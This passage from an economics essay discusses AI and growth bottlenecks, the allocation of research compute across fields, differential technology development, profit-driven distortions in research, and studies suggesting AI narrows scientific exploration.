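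The fast sector does contribute something, since the economy would have grown only 2.7-fold if both sectors had grown by 1% a year. A perfect fast sector therefore doubles output in the long run, but most of that gain comes in the first few decades.

### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. They found that growth could explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas. But if some essential tasks were hard to improve, they would limit growth, however good AI became at the rest.

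Charles Jones has since tried to put numbers on this with Christopher Tonetti. They call the slow, essential tasks "weak links", because the strength of a chain depends on its weakest link. Their model sets θ at about −2.3, a stronger bottleneck than the −1 that Benjamin Jones uses for research. If machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise by this factor:

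gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(−1/θ)

Here s is the share of present spending that goes to those tasks. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely good software would raise output by only about 2% if θ is −1, and by less than 1% if θ is −2.3. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calculates that infinite productivity at tasks making up a third of the economy would raise output by 18%. The same formula gives about 6% for tasks making up 13% of the economy, the automated share at which Davidson and colleagues predict an explosion.

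However, these calculations leave out spillovers, such as drugs or materials that better software might help scientists discover, because they estimate only what perfect software would be worth in its present uses. They also hold fixed the list of tasks that software does.

The full model drops both restrictions. Machines gradually take over more tasks in both research and production, and the resulting ideas make further automation profitable. Jones and Tonetti base the model's settings on American history since 1950. A firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so it gains only afterward, as machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. They estimate that if no more tasks had switched to machines after 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth.

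That figure is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". With stronger bottlenecks, the lost growth falls to 57%. They label the March 2026 draft preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave that February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

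The forecasts depend mostly on how fast machines improve. If they keep improving at the average rate for private business, growth speeds up so slowly that incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth reaches nearly 10% a year by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 despite the model's bottlenecks, unless some essential tasks always need people.

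If 5% of tasks always need people, such as looking after a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class, perfecting the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold. After that, the economy could grow only as fast as people improved at the remaining tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last weak link will be checking AI's work, and that this would prevent a singularity even if people did only 1% of all tasks. With θ at −2.3, perfecting the other 99% would still make the economy about seven times as large.

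### Why the forecasts differ so much

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. That is largely right, but the models also differ in whether one field can advance faster than the others.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research needs the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so automation proceeds at the same pace in research and production. The model also has a single stock of ideas with a β of 3, close to the estimate for the whole economy. It doesn't separate out fields like software or chips, where β is much lower and where AI might do nearly all the research long before it can do jobs such as teaching kindergarten. Davidson and colleagues do include such fields, but their headline figures leave out bottlenecks. A forecast for a world in which a few fields advance much faster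 than the rest needs both separate fields and bottlenecks.

The timing of automation is also in dispute. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen much earlier than Charles Jones assumes, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This timing is a personal judgement, but historical data can't rule it out, because an average over seventy years of tractors, typewriters and computers may be a poor guide to machines that can learn new tasks on their own.

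### Bottlenecks that apply twice

According to Benjamin Jones, growth faces a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks limit progress within each field and slow fields limit the economy as a whole.

Suppose technology in every field grows by 1% a year, and then AI becomes ten times as productive as people at half of the research tasks in half of the fields, but can't help with anything else. With θ at −1, technology in the affected fields then grows by 1.8% a year. The economy grows by about 1.4% a year at first and about 1.25% a century later, even if ideas never get harder to find. If ordinary averages applied across both tasks and fields, growth would start at about 3.25% a year and rise.

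Staying alive likewise requires a working heart, brain, liver and lungs, so curing the diseases of one organ still leaves people exposed to the diseases of the others. Jones lists cancer, heart disease, stroke, dementia, diabetes and chronic lung disease as obstacles to a much longer life, and mental illness, sensory loss and chronic pain as obstacles to a good one.

Suppose there are four fatal diseases, and each kills 1% of people a year at every age. The total risk is 4% a year, so people live for another 25 years on average. Curing one disease lowers the risk to 3% and raises the average to 33 years. Curing a second raises the average to 50, and curing a third raises it to 100. The first cure adds 8 years and the third adds 50, although each lowers the risk by the same amount.

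Real gains would be smaller because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. Someone saved from a heart attack at 75 soon reaches the ages at which cancer and dementia are most common. Each cure would still become more valuable as researchers cured the other diseases. If AI quickly cured cancer but made no progress on dementia, many of the people it saved would live long enough to develop dementia. What oncologists would consider a century of progress might then add only a few years to the average life.

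### When spillovers win

Spillovers and complementarity can both be strong, because a leading field can speed up the fields that hold back total output. In the economy in the table, total output after 50 years would be only 1.4% higher if the fast sector had grown by 20% a year instead of 10%. It would be 62% higher if the fast sector had still grown by 10% but had helped the slow one grow by 2% a year instead of 1%. Once a leading field's products are abundant, most of its further value comes from helping slower fields grow.

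How much progress in one field helps another depends on what is holding the other field back. The same advance in software can help a lot in a branch of biology with years of unstudied data and hardly at all in one that is waiting for the results of a trial.

Some leading fields also produce more widely useful results than others. Almost every science can use cheaper AI researchers, while a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is directly useful to few people outside mathematics. A lead in AI research is therefore more likely to spread to other fields than a lead in pure mathematics, unless the proofs contain methods that other scientists can apply. A field with a modest direct benefit can deserve a large share of computing power if many others depend on it.

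If spillovers are weak and a few fields race ahead, the world may change less than the news from those fields suggests. People would have excellent software and many new theorems, both nearly free, while care for the elderly, housing and clinical trials improved slowly and took up a growing share of income. Measured growth might rise for a decade or two and then fade, as it does in the table. If spillovers are strong, the lead would be temporary, because progress in the leading fields would soon speed up the others. According to Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth won't speed up much in either case until AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

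He adds that the harm from a leading field could arrive sooner than the benefits. Building a new medicine requires every step to work, but an attacker can do great damage by breaking one part of a system that many people depend on. AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would be far from curing most diseases, yet someone could already use it to hack a virology laboratory or the financial system.

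## How should a limited stock of compute be divided among fields?

Imagine a planner with a fixed amount of research compute (the computing power that runs AI researchers and their experiments) to divide among fields such as chip design, plant breeding and medicine. For each field, the planner knows λ and β, as well as v, the value of a 1% gain in the level the field has reached. Benjamin Jones suggests measuring such values in money, for instance by counting the extra output from a productivity gain or using a standard price for a healthy year of life.

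The best division makes the last hour of computing time worth the same in every field that gets any. If one more hour produced $3 worth of progress in plant breeding and $2 worth in chip design, moving an hour from chip design to plant breeding would gain $1. As more hours move, returns fall in plant breeding and rise in chip design, until moving another hour gains nothing. A field gets no compute if its first hour would be worth less than the last hour used in the other fields.

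### Fast progress now or a high level later

What this rule implies depends on whether the planner wants the fastest valuable progress now or the highest level in the long run. Suppose a field's research effort is proportional to its compute. For immediate progress, 1% more compute raises the field's growth rate by λ per cent of itself, so if λ is below 1, the last unit is worth the same everywhere when:

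share of compute ∝ v · λ · current growth rate

We can call this the speed rule. It uses the growth rate a field achieves with the share of compute it gets, so it can test a proposed division. Finding the best division takes another step, and the result can be very uneven. If one field produces twice as much valuable progress as another when both receive equal compute, it should get four times as much compute as the other when λ is 0.5 in both fields, 16 times as much when λ is 0.75, and all of the compute when λ is 1.

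For the long run, suppose each field keeps its compute for so long that almost all of its progress comes after the division. A^β is then proportional to compute raised to the power λ, so 1% more compute eventually raises A by λ/β per cent. This gives the level rule:

share of compute ∝ v · λ / β

The two rules can recommend very different splits. Suppose a young field grows by 10% a year with a β of 5, an old one grows by 2% with a β of 0.5, and v and λ are the same in both. If the fields grow at those rates when the young one has 83% of the compute, that split satisfies the speed rule. Under the level rule, the young field would get only 9%, because its easy ideas will soon run out.

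The rules differ much less for fields with a long history of steady growth. A field's steady growth rate equals λ/β times the growth rate of its research effort, so if effort has grown at similar rates across fields, a field's growth rate reflects its β. The rules differ mainly for fields that have recently begun to grow quickly or that funders have neglected.

A planner who will judge the results after T years needs something in between:

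share of compute ∝ v · λ · g · T / (1 + β · g · T)

Here g is the field's initial growth rate. This becomes the speed rule when T is short and the level rule when T is long. The change happens at around 1/(β · g) years, which is about 15 years for chips at their historical pace and 20 for the American economy. If AI made research start out ten times as fast, the change would happen after about 1.5 years for chips and 2 for the economy. A planner with a large surge of AI labour should therefore take depletion into account almost immediately.

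### Chips against everything else

Applying the level rule to two "fields", chip density (β = 0.2) and general productivity (β = 3.4), shows how much v matters. (The 3.4 is an early estimate for the American economy, and the later estimate of 3.1 gives nearly the same results.) If both fields have the same v and the same λ, chips get 1/0.2 = 5 parts and general productivity gets 1/3.4 = 0.29 parts, or about 94% and 6%. The table shows how the split changes when a percent of chip density is worth less than a percent of general productivity. These figures illustrate the rule and are not a proposed budget.

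| Value of 1% more chip density, compared with 1% more general productivity | Share for chips | Share for general productivity |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 94% | 6% |
| 1/10 | 63% | 37% |
| 1/17 | 50% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 85% |
| 1/1,000 | 2% | 98% |

The top row can't be right. Transistor counts grew by 35% a year, while the productivity of the whole economy grew by about 1.6%. Even if chips had caused all of that productivity growth, a 1% increase in chip density would have raised general productivity by only about 1/22 of a percent, and chips would get 44% of the compute. Productivity statistics probably understate the gains from better computers, but the understatement would have to be very large to justify a 94% share.

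Setting v equal across fields isn't neutral either, because the result depends on the units used to measure progress. Counting components per unit of length instead of area doubles the β of chips, so equal values would give chips only 89% of the compute. But the true v also doubles, since a 1% gain per unit of length is about a 2% gain per unit of area. The level rule therefore gives the same answer in any units, provided v is estimated from what the progress is worth.

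### What compute can't buy

Both rules assume that more compute means proportionally more research effort. In most fields it doesn't, since compute helps only through the tasks it can do. In Jones's task model, a small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to the machines' share of research spending. The same holds for a small increase in the amount of machine work, so the speed rule needs another factor:

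share of compute ∝ v · λ · current growth rate · (compute's share of research spending)

If two fields are alike except that computing makes up 60% of research costs in one and 3% in the other, the first should get 20 times as much compute. When θ is below zero, the benefit of extra compute also shrinks as a field gets more of it, so a field can have a high priority for its first thousand chips and almost none for the next ten thousand.

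The division of compute should also account for human researchers, who already work in particular fields and can't easily move. Where AI can do the same work as people, the rules apply to their combined effort. Suppose people supply 60 units of effort, split evenly between two fields, and the planner has 40 units of AI labour to add. If the level rule calls for a 94:6 split, the field assigned 6% already has 30 units, five times its share, so all the AI labour should go to the other field.

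Complementarity between fields has the opposite effect. If people need the products of two fields and total output is their harmonic average, a field at a tenth of the other's level has ten times the other's v, and its v keeps rising as it falls further behind. But the field may lag because compute does little for it. If it has ten times the value per percent but only a fortieth of the leader's response to compute, it should get a quarter as much compute as the leader. The planner might do far more for it with laboratories or nurses, if the budget allows for them.

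### Fields that help other fields

So far, v has counted only what a field's progress is worth directly. Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, work out how much more a field deserves if others build on its discoveries. In their model, scientists in each field are more productive when the fields they draw on know more. Their discoveries add to their own field's knowledge, which then helps the next round of research elsewhere. The best share for a field is proportional to a sum:

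direct value + value to fields that build on it + value to fields that build on those + …

Each further step from one discovery to the next counts for less because it takes time. Liu and Ma discount the future by 5% a year and estimate from patents that the effect of past discoveries on new ones has a half-life of about four years, which makes each step worth about 77% of the one before. So in the version of the model without foreign knowledge, only about 23% of the allocation reflects the direct value of research, and the rest reflects its benefit to later research in the same field or in others.

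Suppose, for example, that people value only medicine, and that medical research draws half of its knowledge from medicine and half from a tool-making field that draws only on itself. With Liu and Ma's numbers, a planner should put 63% of research into tools. A planner who discounts the future by 50% a year would put in just 15%, because the benefits of basic research arrive late.

To apply the model, Liu and Ma used the citations in more than 36 million patents to map which technologies build on which. Long-run growth would be highest if the most central of 131 technology classes got about ten times as much research as the 20th and 30 times as much as the 50th. Medical science, computing and basic electrical components, a class that includes semiconductors, rank highest. American research spending in 2010–2014 broadly followed this pattern, but basic electrical components received only about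 55% of their ideal share, while telecommunications received too much. Adopting the ideal allocation would be worth as much to Americans as 8% more consumption in every year.

The 8% estimate is fragile because it is directly proportional to an assumed link between knowledge and productivity. In an earlier draft, Liu and Ma estimated that the United States could gain more than 19.6% just by becoming as efficient as Japan. The evidence that spillovers exist is stronger. Liu and Ma used changes in research taxes to separate the influence of one field on another from growth that happens in both at once. They found that a field's patenting rises after innovation in the fields it cites, but not after innovation in the fields that cite it. At the firm level, *Heterogeneous Peer Effects with Endogenous Network Formation* (2026) also finds the largest spillovers mostly in computing and communications,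 chemicals, and drugs and medicine.

The ranking of fields depends on which links the network includes. Chen, Liu and Ma (2025), in slides also titled *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, add scientific fields to the network and find that these are more central than technologies. The World Wide Web ranked first in 2000 and machine learning in 2020. Computing as a patent class ranked second in the patent-only network for 2010, but only 12th in the expanded one. Such a ranking would be a poor basis for dividing compute, especially if it is based on research that people did before AI could do much of it.

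Liu and Ma's main model also gives every field the same diminishing returns, an assumption the level rule was meant to correct. We can combine their model with the level rule in the chip example. Suppose a 1% increase in chip density is directly worth a 0.01% increase in general productivity, but also makes other research 0.1% more productive. With a β of 3.4, that spillover eventually raises general productivity by 0.1/3.4, or about 0.03%. The indirect benefit is about three times the direct one, so chips' share of compute rises from 15% to 40%, even though the spillover would be hard to detect statistically.

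### Fast fields first or slow fields first?

In Liu and Ma's main model, the order doesn't matter, because the best shares stay the same forever, whatever state each field is in. This result depends on the simplifying assumption that a 1% gain in a field always helps the others by the same percentage. They point out that the best shares would change over time without it. A deadline would also change them, because tools that arrive just before it come too late to be used.

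The case for giving compute to fast fields first is that they build tools for the slow ones. It is strongest for research that lets AI run on less compute, since this in effect enlarges the stock. Suppose a planner with ten years uses all of the first year's compute on AI efficiency. The other fields get nine years of compute instead of ten, so they gain if efficiency rises by more than about 11% (ignoring crowding). Recent gains have been well above that, but the planner should count only gains that AI companies wouldn't have made anyway. In the network model of Davidson and colleagues, there is a further benefit because higher output funds more research.

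The argument for giving compute to slow fields first is that some of their experiments take years no matter how much compute they have. A field that runs five-year trials one after another can finish two in a decade, but only one if it starts a year late. More compute later can't make up for that delay, whereas a mathematician who starts a year late with better AI may lose nothing.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different resources. Slow fields need an early start, but designing a trial or deciding which blood samples to store takes little compute compared with what AI research can use. The planner can give slow fields enough compute to start their longest experiments immediately, put most of the rest into tools, and shift compute back to the slow fields when their data come in.

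Deciding when to start is difficult when starting early uses up something scarce. A rare disease, for example, may have only enough patients for one trial at a time. If waiting two years would raise a drug's chance of success from 10% to 20%, starting now could occupy those patients for five years with an inferior candidate. With plenty of patients and money, the planner could run both trials. The prospect of better tools can therefore be a reason to wait, but mainly in fields that can't run experiments side by side.

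### Should safety count as well as value?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 for differential technological development, which means slowing down harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) develop the idea into advice for research funders. They recommend considering how technologies interact instead of judging each one alone, and cite low-emission energy as a case where changing the timing of technologies has already reduced harm.

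They favour advancing three kinds of technology. Defensive technologies protect people from a threat, as a vaccine does. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as better containment does for a virus laboratory. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

The order of research can matter even if the world ends up with the same technologies. Suppose a new method in biology and a defence against its misuse would each take a year if they had all the compute. Building the method first exposes the world to misuse for a year, while building the defence first avoids that exposure but delays the method's benefits by a year. Say those benefits are worth $10 billion a year and misuse could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. Building the defence first is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster in the exposed year is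 above 0.1%. In the allocation rules, this means adding any reduction in risk to a field's v and subtracting any increase. If v falls below zero, the field should get no compute.

The main objection is that the effects of research are hard to predict. Studying how a virus spreads can help people design a vaccine or a weapon, and the researchers may not know which until they have finished. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. Early on, a technology is easy to steer but its effects are unknown, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to change.

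Sandbrink and colleagues agree that their approach requires people to foresee effects and influence timing, and conclude that both are sometimes possible. They add in their 2022 working paper, *Differential technology development*, that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. This answers Collingridge fairly well, since people can fund a defence against an existing threat without having had to predict it. A late defence doesn't help with threats that would do most of their damage before anyone could respond.

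Mistakes about which projects reduce risk also do more harm than they appear to. Suppose a planner favours ten projects as risk-reducing, but only six reduce risk and the other four each increase it by as much as each of the six reduces it. The net benefit is that of two good projects, but the planner has given up whatever the compute for all ten could have produced elsewhere.

The effects of research are hardest to predict in the fields with the largest spillovers. Machine learning can contribute to almost any science. This breadth makes it attractive under Liu and Ma's reasoning, but it also means that machine learning can help both attackers and defenders. A safety weight is easier to justify for a narrow project close to practical use, such as detecting new viruses in sewage, than for a whole field.

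## What steers research effort in practice?

A small number of companies own most of the chips that run advanced AI, and how they use them depends largely on what they can sell and what their models already do well. Governments provide a smaller amount of computing time for their own purposes, and no one plans how the world's research compute is divided overall.

### Who owns the computers

An AI company can use its chips to serve customers, to develop its next model, or to work on problems outside AI, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures. Customers pay immediately and a better model attracts more of them, so other sciences have to compete with both uses for chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving customers. The research was mainly on AI itself. Scientists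 who used ChatGPT count among the customers, so these figures don't show how much computing went to biology or chemistry.

Even a tiny share of a company's computing budget can change a field, though. If Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of the cost per result also applies to failed attempts, all the attempts behind OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics cost between $400,000 and $4 million in computing. That would be less than 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. When a company chooses which field to spend on, it may pass over others that were just as promising.

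Public programmes choose differently. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and gives academics free time on computers that federal agencies and companies supply. A presidential order of November 2025 created the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform for AI research. The order lists advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information and semiconductors as priorities. These priorities suit a department that runs physics laboratories, but they leave out farming and most of medicine, however valuable progress there would be. Britain's AI Research Resource and the European Union's AI Factories also offer time on public supercomputers. Where scientists have to apply for that time, fields whose researchers already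 know how to use large computers probably have an advantage.

### Why profit draws a crowd

In the model in Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), researchers crowd into the most attractive problems even though whoever solves a problem receives its full value to society. The model deliberately leaves out an obvious reason for companies to choose the wrong problems, which is that they can't charge for all the good a discovery does.

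An example with two researchers and two problems shows why. Suppose solving a hot problem is worth $30 million and solving a quiet one is worth $20 million. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either. If two researchers work independently on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will solve it, since both fail a quarter of the time.

If the researchers split up, they can expect to produce $15 million from the hot problem and $10 million from the quiet one, or $25 million in all. If both work on the hot problem, they can expect only $22.5 million. Even so, each expects $11.25 million from sharing the hot problem and $10 million from moving to the quiet one, so neither moves. Moving would cost a researcher $1.25 million and earn the colleague another $3.75 million, but the researcher has no reason to consider the colleague's gain.

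When there are many researchers, they keep joining a problem until the average reward there is no better than elsewhere. But the best division of researchers across problems depends on how much the last person to join each problem adds, which on a crowded problem is much less than the average.

This kind of waste doesn't show up in the idea production function if λ is constant and the same in every field. The last researcher then adds the same fraction of the average researcher's contribution everywhere, so competing firms divide their effort as the speed rule requires. Hopenhayn and Squintani prove the equivalent result for their model. But λ can't stay constant for a single problem, because the chance of solving it can't exceed 100%. Beyond some point, extra researchers add almost nothing, and the most valuable problems reach that point first. λ can also differ between fields, and competition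 sends too much effort to those where crowding is worse.

Crowding becomes a bigger problem when researchers have more time. In another of the paper's examples, the hot problem is worth 3 and the quiet one is worth 1. One researcher has a 37.5% chance of solving either in a year, and two together have a 50% chance. With only one year, splitting up and sharing the hot problem are equally good. With two years, splitting up in the first is slightly better, for an expected total of 2.55 instead of 2.50, because the hot problem will still be there next year if nobody has solved it. But a researcher whose colleague has chosen the hot problem expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the quiet one, so both work on the hot problem.

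The waste is worse when researchers have to pay to change problems. Suppose the least valuable problem that anyone works on is worth $2 million, and a hot one is worth $10 million. Researchers join the hot problem until the total cost of moving them elsewhere after somebody solves it equals the $8 million difference. If it costs $100,000 to move each researcher, 80 join. All the research is then worth only as much as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem.

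In this model, making moves cheaper doesn't reduce the waste unless they become completely free. If moving a researcher costs $10,000, 800 join and the waste is the same. This would also be true of AI researchers, even though they can change fields far more easily than people can.

Patents also don't stop too many researchers from working on the same problem, because they give ownership of a solution, and the crowding happens because nobody owns the unsolved problem. An owner would hire only as many researchers as the problem needed. This suggests that crowding should waste less effort when a few companies hold most of the compute, because a company has little reason to make its own teams race each other. But those companies' priorities would then have more influence over what gets researched.

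In the model, competition can cause crowding, but the model doesn't measure how much occurs in practice. When researchers can't move and problem values follow a Pareto distribution, the best division of researchers is worth up to about 20% more than the market's. Nobody has fitted that distribution to real research problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani point out that patent applications in computing and electronics have far outnumbered those in every other area since 1995, and that many people saw the dot-com bubble as excessive concentration. Both could be signs of crowding, or computing could have had the best opportunities.

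A problem can be hot because it is easy or cheap to solve rather than important, so the same forces can draw too many researchers to small improvements. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, likewise find that firms race towards easy but less valuable discoveries. Firms in their model also take on difficult inventions when they can keep more of the value.

### When the best-paid research isn't the most useful

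The share of a discovery's value that a company can keep varies widely. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) reports that Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics in the 2010s and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. A company that looked only at sales would assign its researchers to supplements rather than antibiotics.

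Acemoglu tries to measure such distortions by comparing pairs of technologies that do similar jobs. He estimates how strongly research responds to incentives, and how much past progress in a technology eases further progress in it. He then adds rough figures for profit margins or for harm to other people. The table gives his main results. A ratio of 0.43 means that society would be best off if the amount of curative technology relative to preventative technology were 43% of what the market provides.

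| Technology the market favours | Alternative | Source of the distortion | Best ratio ÷ market ratio | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Tools that make workers more productive | Firms ignore what displaced workers lose | 0.79–0.82 | About 1% of consumption |
| Cures and late treatment | Prevention | Higher profit margins on cures | 0.43–0.45 | 5–6% of health-care consumption |
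| Fossil-fuel car technology | Clean car technology | Climate damage in the US | 0.44–0.57 | 2–3% of consumption |

In medicine, he estimates that prices are about 170% above cost for cures and 46% for prevention. A melanoma drug approved in 2011 cost $120,000 for a four-dose course and extended life by about four months. When he compares health gains instead of profit margins, a dollar spent on prevention buys about 60% more healthy life than one spent on cures, and the estimated loss rises to 17–18%. For cars, counting worldwide climate damage would leave almost no case for further fossil-fuel innovation.

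These figures are only suggestive, as Acemoglu says. The automation ratio drops to 0.34 in one alternative calculation, and the medical ratio to between 0.11 and 0.17 in several. The evidence that incentives steer research is better than the evidence on how much harm this does. The evidence on incentives includes research responding to ageing workforces and fuel prices, which researchers didn't choose. The loss figures, however, depend on a simple model and rough estimates of profits and damage.

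In the same data, medical research follows need only weakly. Across 279 diseases and 193 countries, when a disease's burden in a country rose by 1%, that country's research on it eventually rose by only 0.11% to 0.14%. If the value of curing a disease rises in proportion to its burden, the increase under the level rule would be roughly 1%. This gap probably overstates the failure, since a country can use treatments developed elsewhere. The estimate is also a correlation, so other changes in a country's health system could affect it.

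Acemoglu applies the argument to AI research without quantifying it. He says many AI researchers most admire systems that match people at a task, which makes automation a better way to build a reputation than tools that help people do their jobs. He leaves such enthusiasm out of his estimates because it is hard to tell a fad from a good bet. If he is right, this may affect which AI tools are available to scientists. A laboratory might get a system that replaces its analyst when a better instrument for the analyst would have been more useful.

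### Looking where the data are

Research also goes where AI works, which is often where a lot of data already exists. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, looked for this pattern in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it flagged 310,957 of 41.3 million papers. They then mapped the papers so that similar topics lie close together, and measured how much of the map a sample of papers covers.

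Samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. The range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Data availability seemed to be a major reason, because AI spread fastest in topics with plenty of data.

Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds". Some of the papers that don't cite each other are extremely similar, so their authors may be duplicating work without knowing it. These groups resemble the crowds in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, except that the scientists compete for recognition instead of profit.

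These findings are correlations. A scientist with a large dataset may choose a popular topic because of the data, and would have done so without AI. Hao and colleagues still find higher output and citation counts among scientists who use AI when they compare people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause. The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and doesn't mean that science as a whole has become 4.63% narrower. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, too few to have narrowed science much. Most of the evidence also comes from the decades before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant training a model on one's own data.

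Chatbots need no such data, and they seem to have spread more evenly. *This Time Is Different* (2026) uses the Gini coefficient to compare how evenly AI terms spread across academic fields. The coefficient is 0 when every field has an equal share and close to 1 when one field has everything. It was 0.656 for the methods behind generative AI and 0.451 for ready-made tools such as ChatGPT. 20% of the papers on tools had an author from computer science, compared with 38% of the papers on methods. The humanities, which had made little use of earlier kinds of AI, took up generative AI quickly.

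This is some evidence that tractability will steer researchers less as AI gets easier to use. But the analysis treats any paper with a term like "ChatGPT" in its title or abstract as a case of adoption, so a study of students who cheat with ChatGPT counts as adoption by education researchers. Even if adoption is spread evenly across fields, researchers within each field could still be using AI on narrow topics.

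### Do AI agents propose narrower ideas?

If AI chooses research questions as well as helping to answer them, its habits will affect what gets studied. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI agents sets of five related papers and asked for new research ideas. They combined five agent designs with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. The agents were told to produce novel ideas, in one case something "unlike anything seen before".

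The AI agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same research areas, and they were narrower in every field except mathematics. In all 12 fields, they also stayed closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those starting papers did. About 90% of the ideas introduced a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only about 10% involved a new question. The agents almost always kept the existing question in mathematics and the natural sciences, so the exception for mathematics doesn't mean that AI was choosing original problems there.

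This is more direct evidence than a study of published papers, because the agents produced the narrower ideas themselves and no scientist's choice of topic could explain it. But it doesn't show what scientists decide to study after seeing the agents' proposals. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents. Most of them could search for more papers, but human authors bring years of reading, unpublished results and conversations with colleagues. Four of the five models were fairly small (8 to 35 billion parameters), but the result for the fifth, GPT-5.4, is harder to dismiss because its ideas were the least spread out.

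Other evidence suggests that the variety of AI hypotheses depends on the kind of model. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 26 AI systems propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent papers. Models that reason at length before answering gave more varied hypotheses than those that don't. But every system was less likely than human scientists to propose that something has no effect. Such hypotheses can stop a field from pursuing a mistake, but journals rarely publish them, so AI has few examples to learn from.

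Scientists' tastes may narrow the choice further. In the same study, 6,749 authors rated AI hypotheses based on their own papers. They were most willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. The preference for safe ideas was stronger in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there. These ratings don't show what the scientists went on to study, but they suggest that if an AI favors safe ideas, a person in charge won't necessarily correct for it.

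Bao and colleagues also looked for effects in 38.9 million papers on medicine and social science. The share of abstracts that report no null result had been falling for years, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where scientists use AI more. The timing is suggestive, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in those years. For example, medical research was moving on from the pandemic.

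### Why AI might help a mature field less

In the same paper's simulation, the best amount of AI use depends on how much research a field has already done. AI lets scientists run more studies, but studies that use the same AI tend to have the same errors. Averaging many studies removes the errors that differ between them but not the ones they share.

Suppose a study's own error is typically 10 units, and AI doubles the number of studies but adds a shared error of 1 unit to all of them. In a young field with four studies, the average of their results has a typical error of 5 units, and AI lowers it to about 3.7. In a mature field with 400 studies, the error starts at only 0.5 units, and AI raises it to about 1.1.

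In the simulation, AI also makes scientists less likely to publish null results, which makes small effects look larger than they are. Net knowledge, which would be 1 if a field made no errors, reaches 0.47 with this publication bias and 0.76 without it.

Bao and colleagues' simulation assumes that AI causes shared errors, so its result for mature fields follows from that assumption and doesn't establish cause or correlation in real science. The result applies to fields that combine many noisy measurements, such as medicine or psychology, but not to mathematicians checking a single proof in Lean. Where AI does cause shared errors, they add to the effect of depletion, and AI companies have little reason to take them into account. Shared errors do the most harm in mature fields, which may also attract AI because they usually have the most data.

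### How far is this from a division by value?

Small differences in profit can shift a lot of compute. Suppose two fields are alike, so an even split of compute would be best, but companies can charge for twice as much of the value of progress in one of them. Under the speed rule with λ at 0.75, companies seeking the highest immediate return would give that field 16 times as much compute as the other, or 94% of the total.

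The favoured field would then advance 61% faster than with an even split, and the neglected one 80% more slowly. Yet the total value of progress would be only about 10% lower, because the extra compute in the favoured field still produces some progress. This may be why Acemoglu finds fairly modest losses from large distortions. The imbalance would also shrink as the favoured field used up its easy ideas, until it had only twice as much compute as the other. But if people need the products of both fields, the loss starts at 10% and grows, because the neglected field increasingly limits the total.

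It is harder to say how much harm comes from choosing topics for their tractability, because planners should also send compute where it works. But the supply of data depends on what earlier scientists happened to collect. Hao and colleagues found that AI's spread across topics was almost unrelated to funding priorities or to a topic's past influence. Neither is a good measure of value, but some connection would have been likely if AI had spread according to value. They recommend AI systems that help scientists make new observations, which would also open up topics where data are scarce.

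Governments could offset the profit motive by paying more for research in neglected fields, as Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest. Such payments are difficult to get exactly right. According to Bryan and Lemus, a policy that fully corrects the direction of research has to depend on the inventions firms could have made but didn't, and patents and prizes reward only those they did make. Acemoglu is more hopeful about distortions that economists can measure, such as profit margins and pollution. For example, a government can find out that firms earn too little from prevention without knowing which vaccine will work.

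## Would safety research keep pace with research on AI capabilities?

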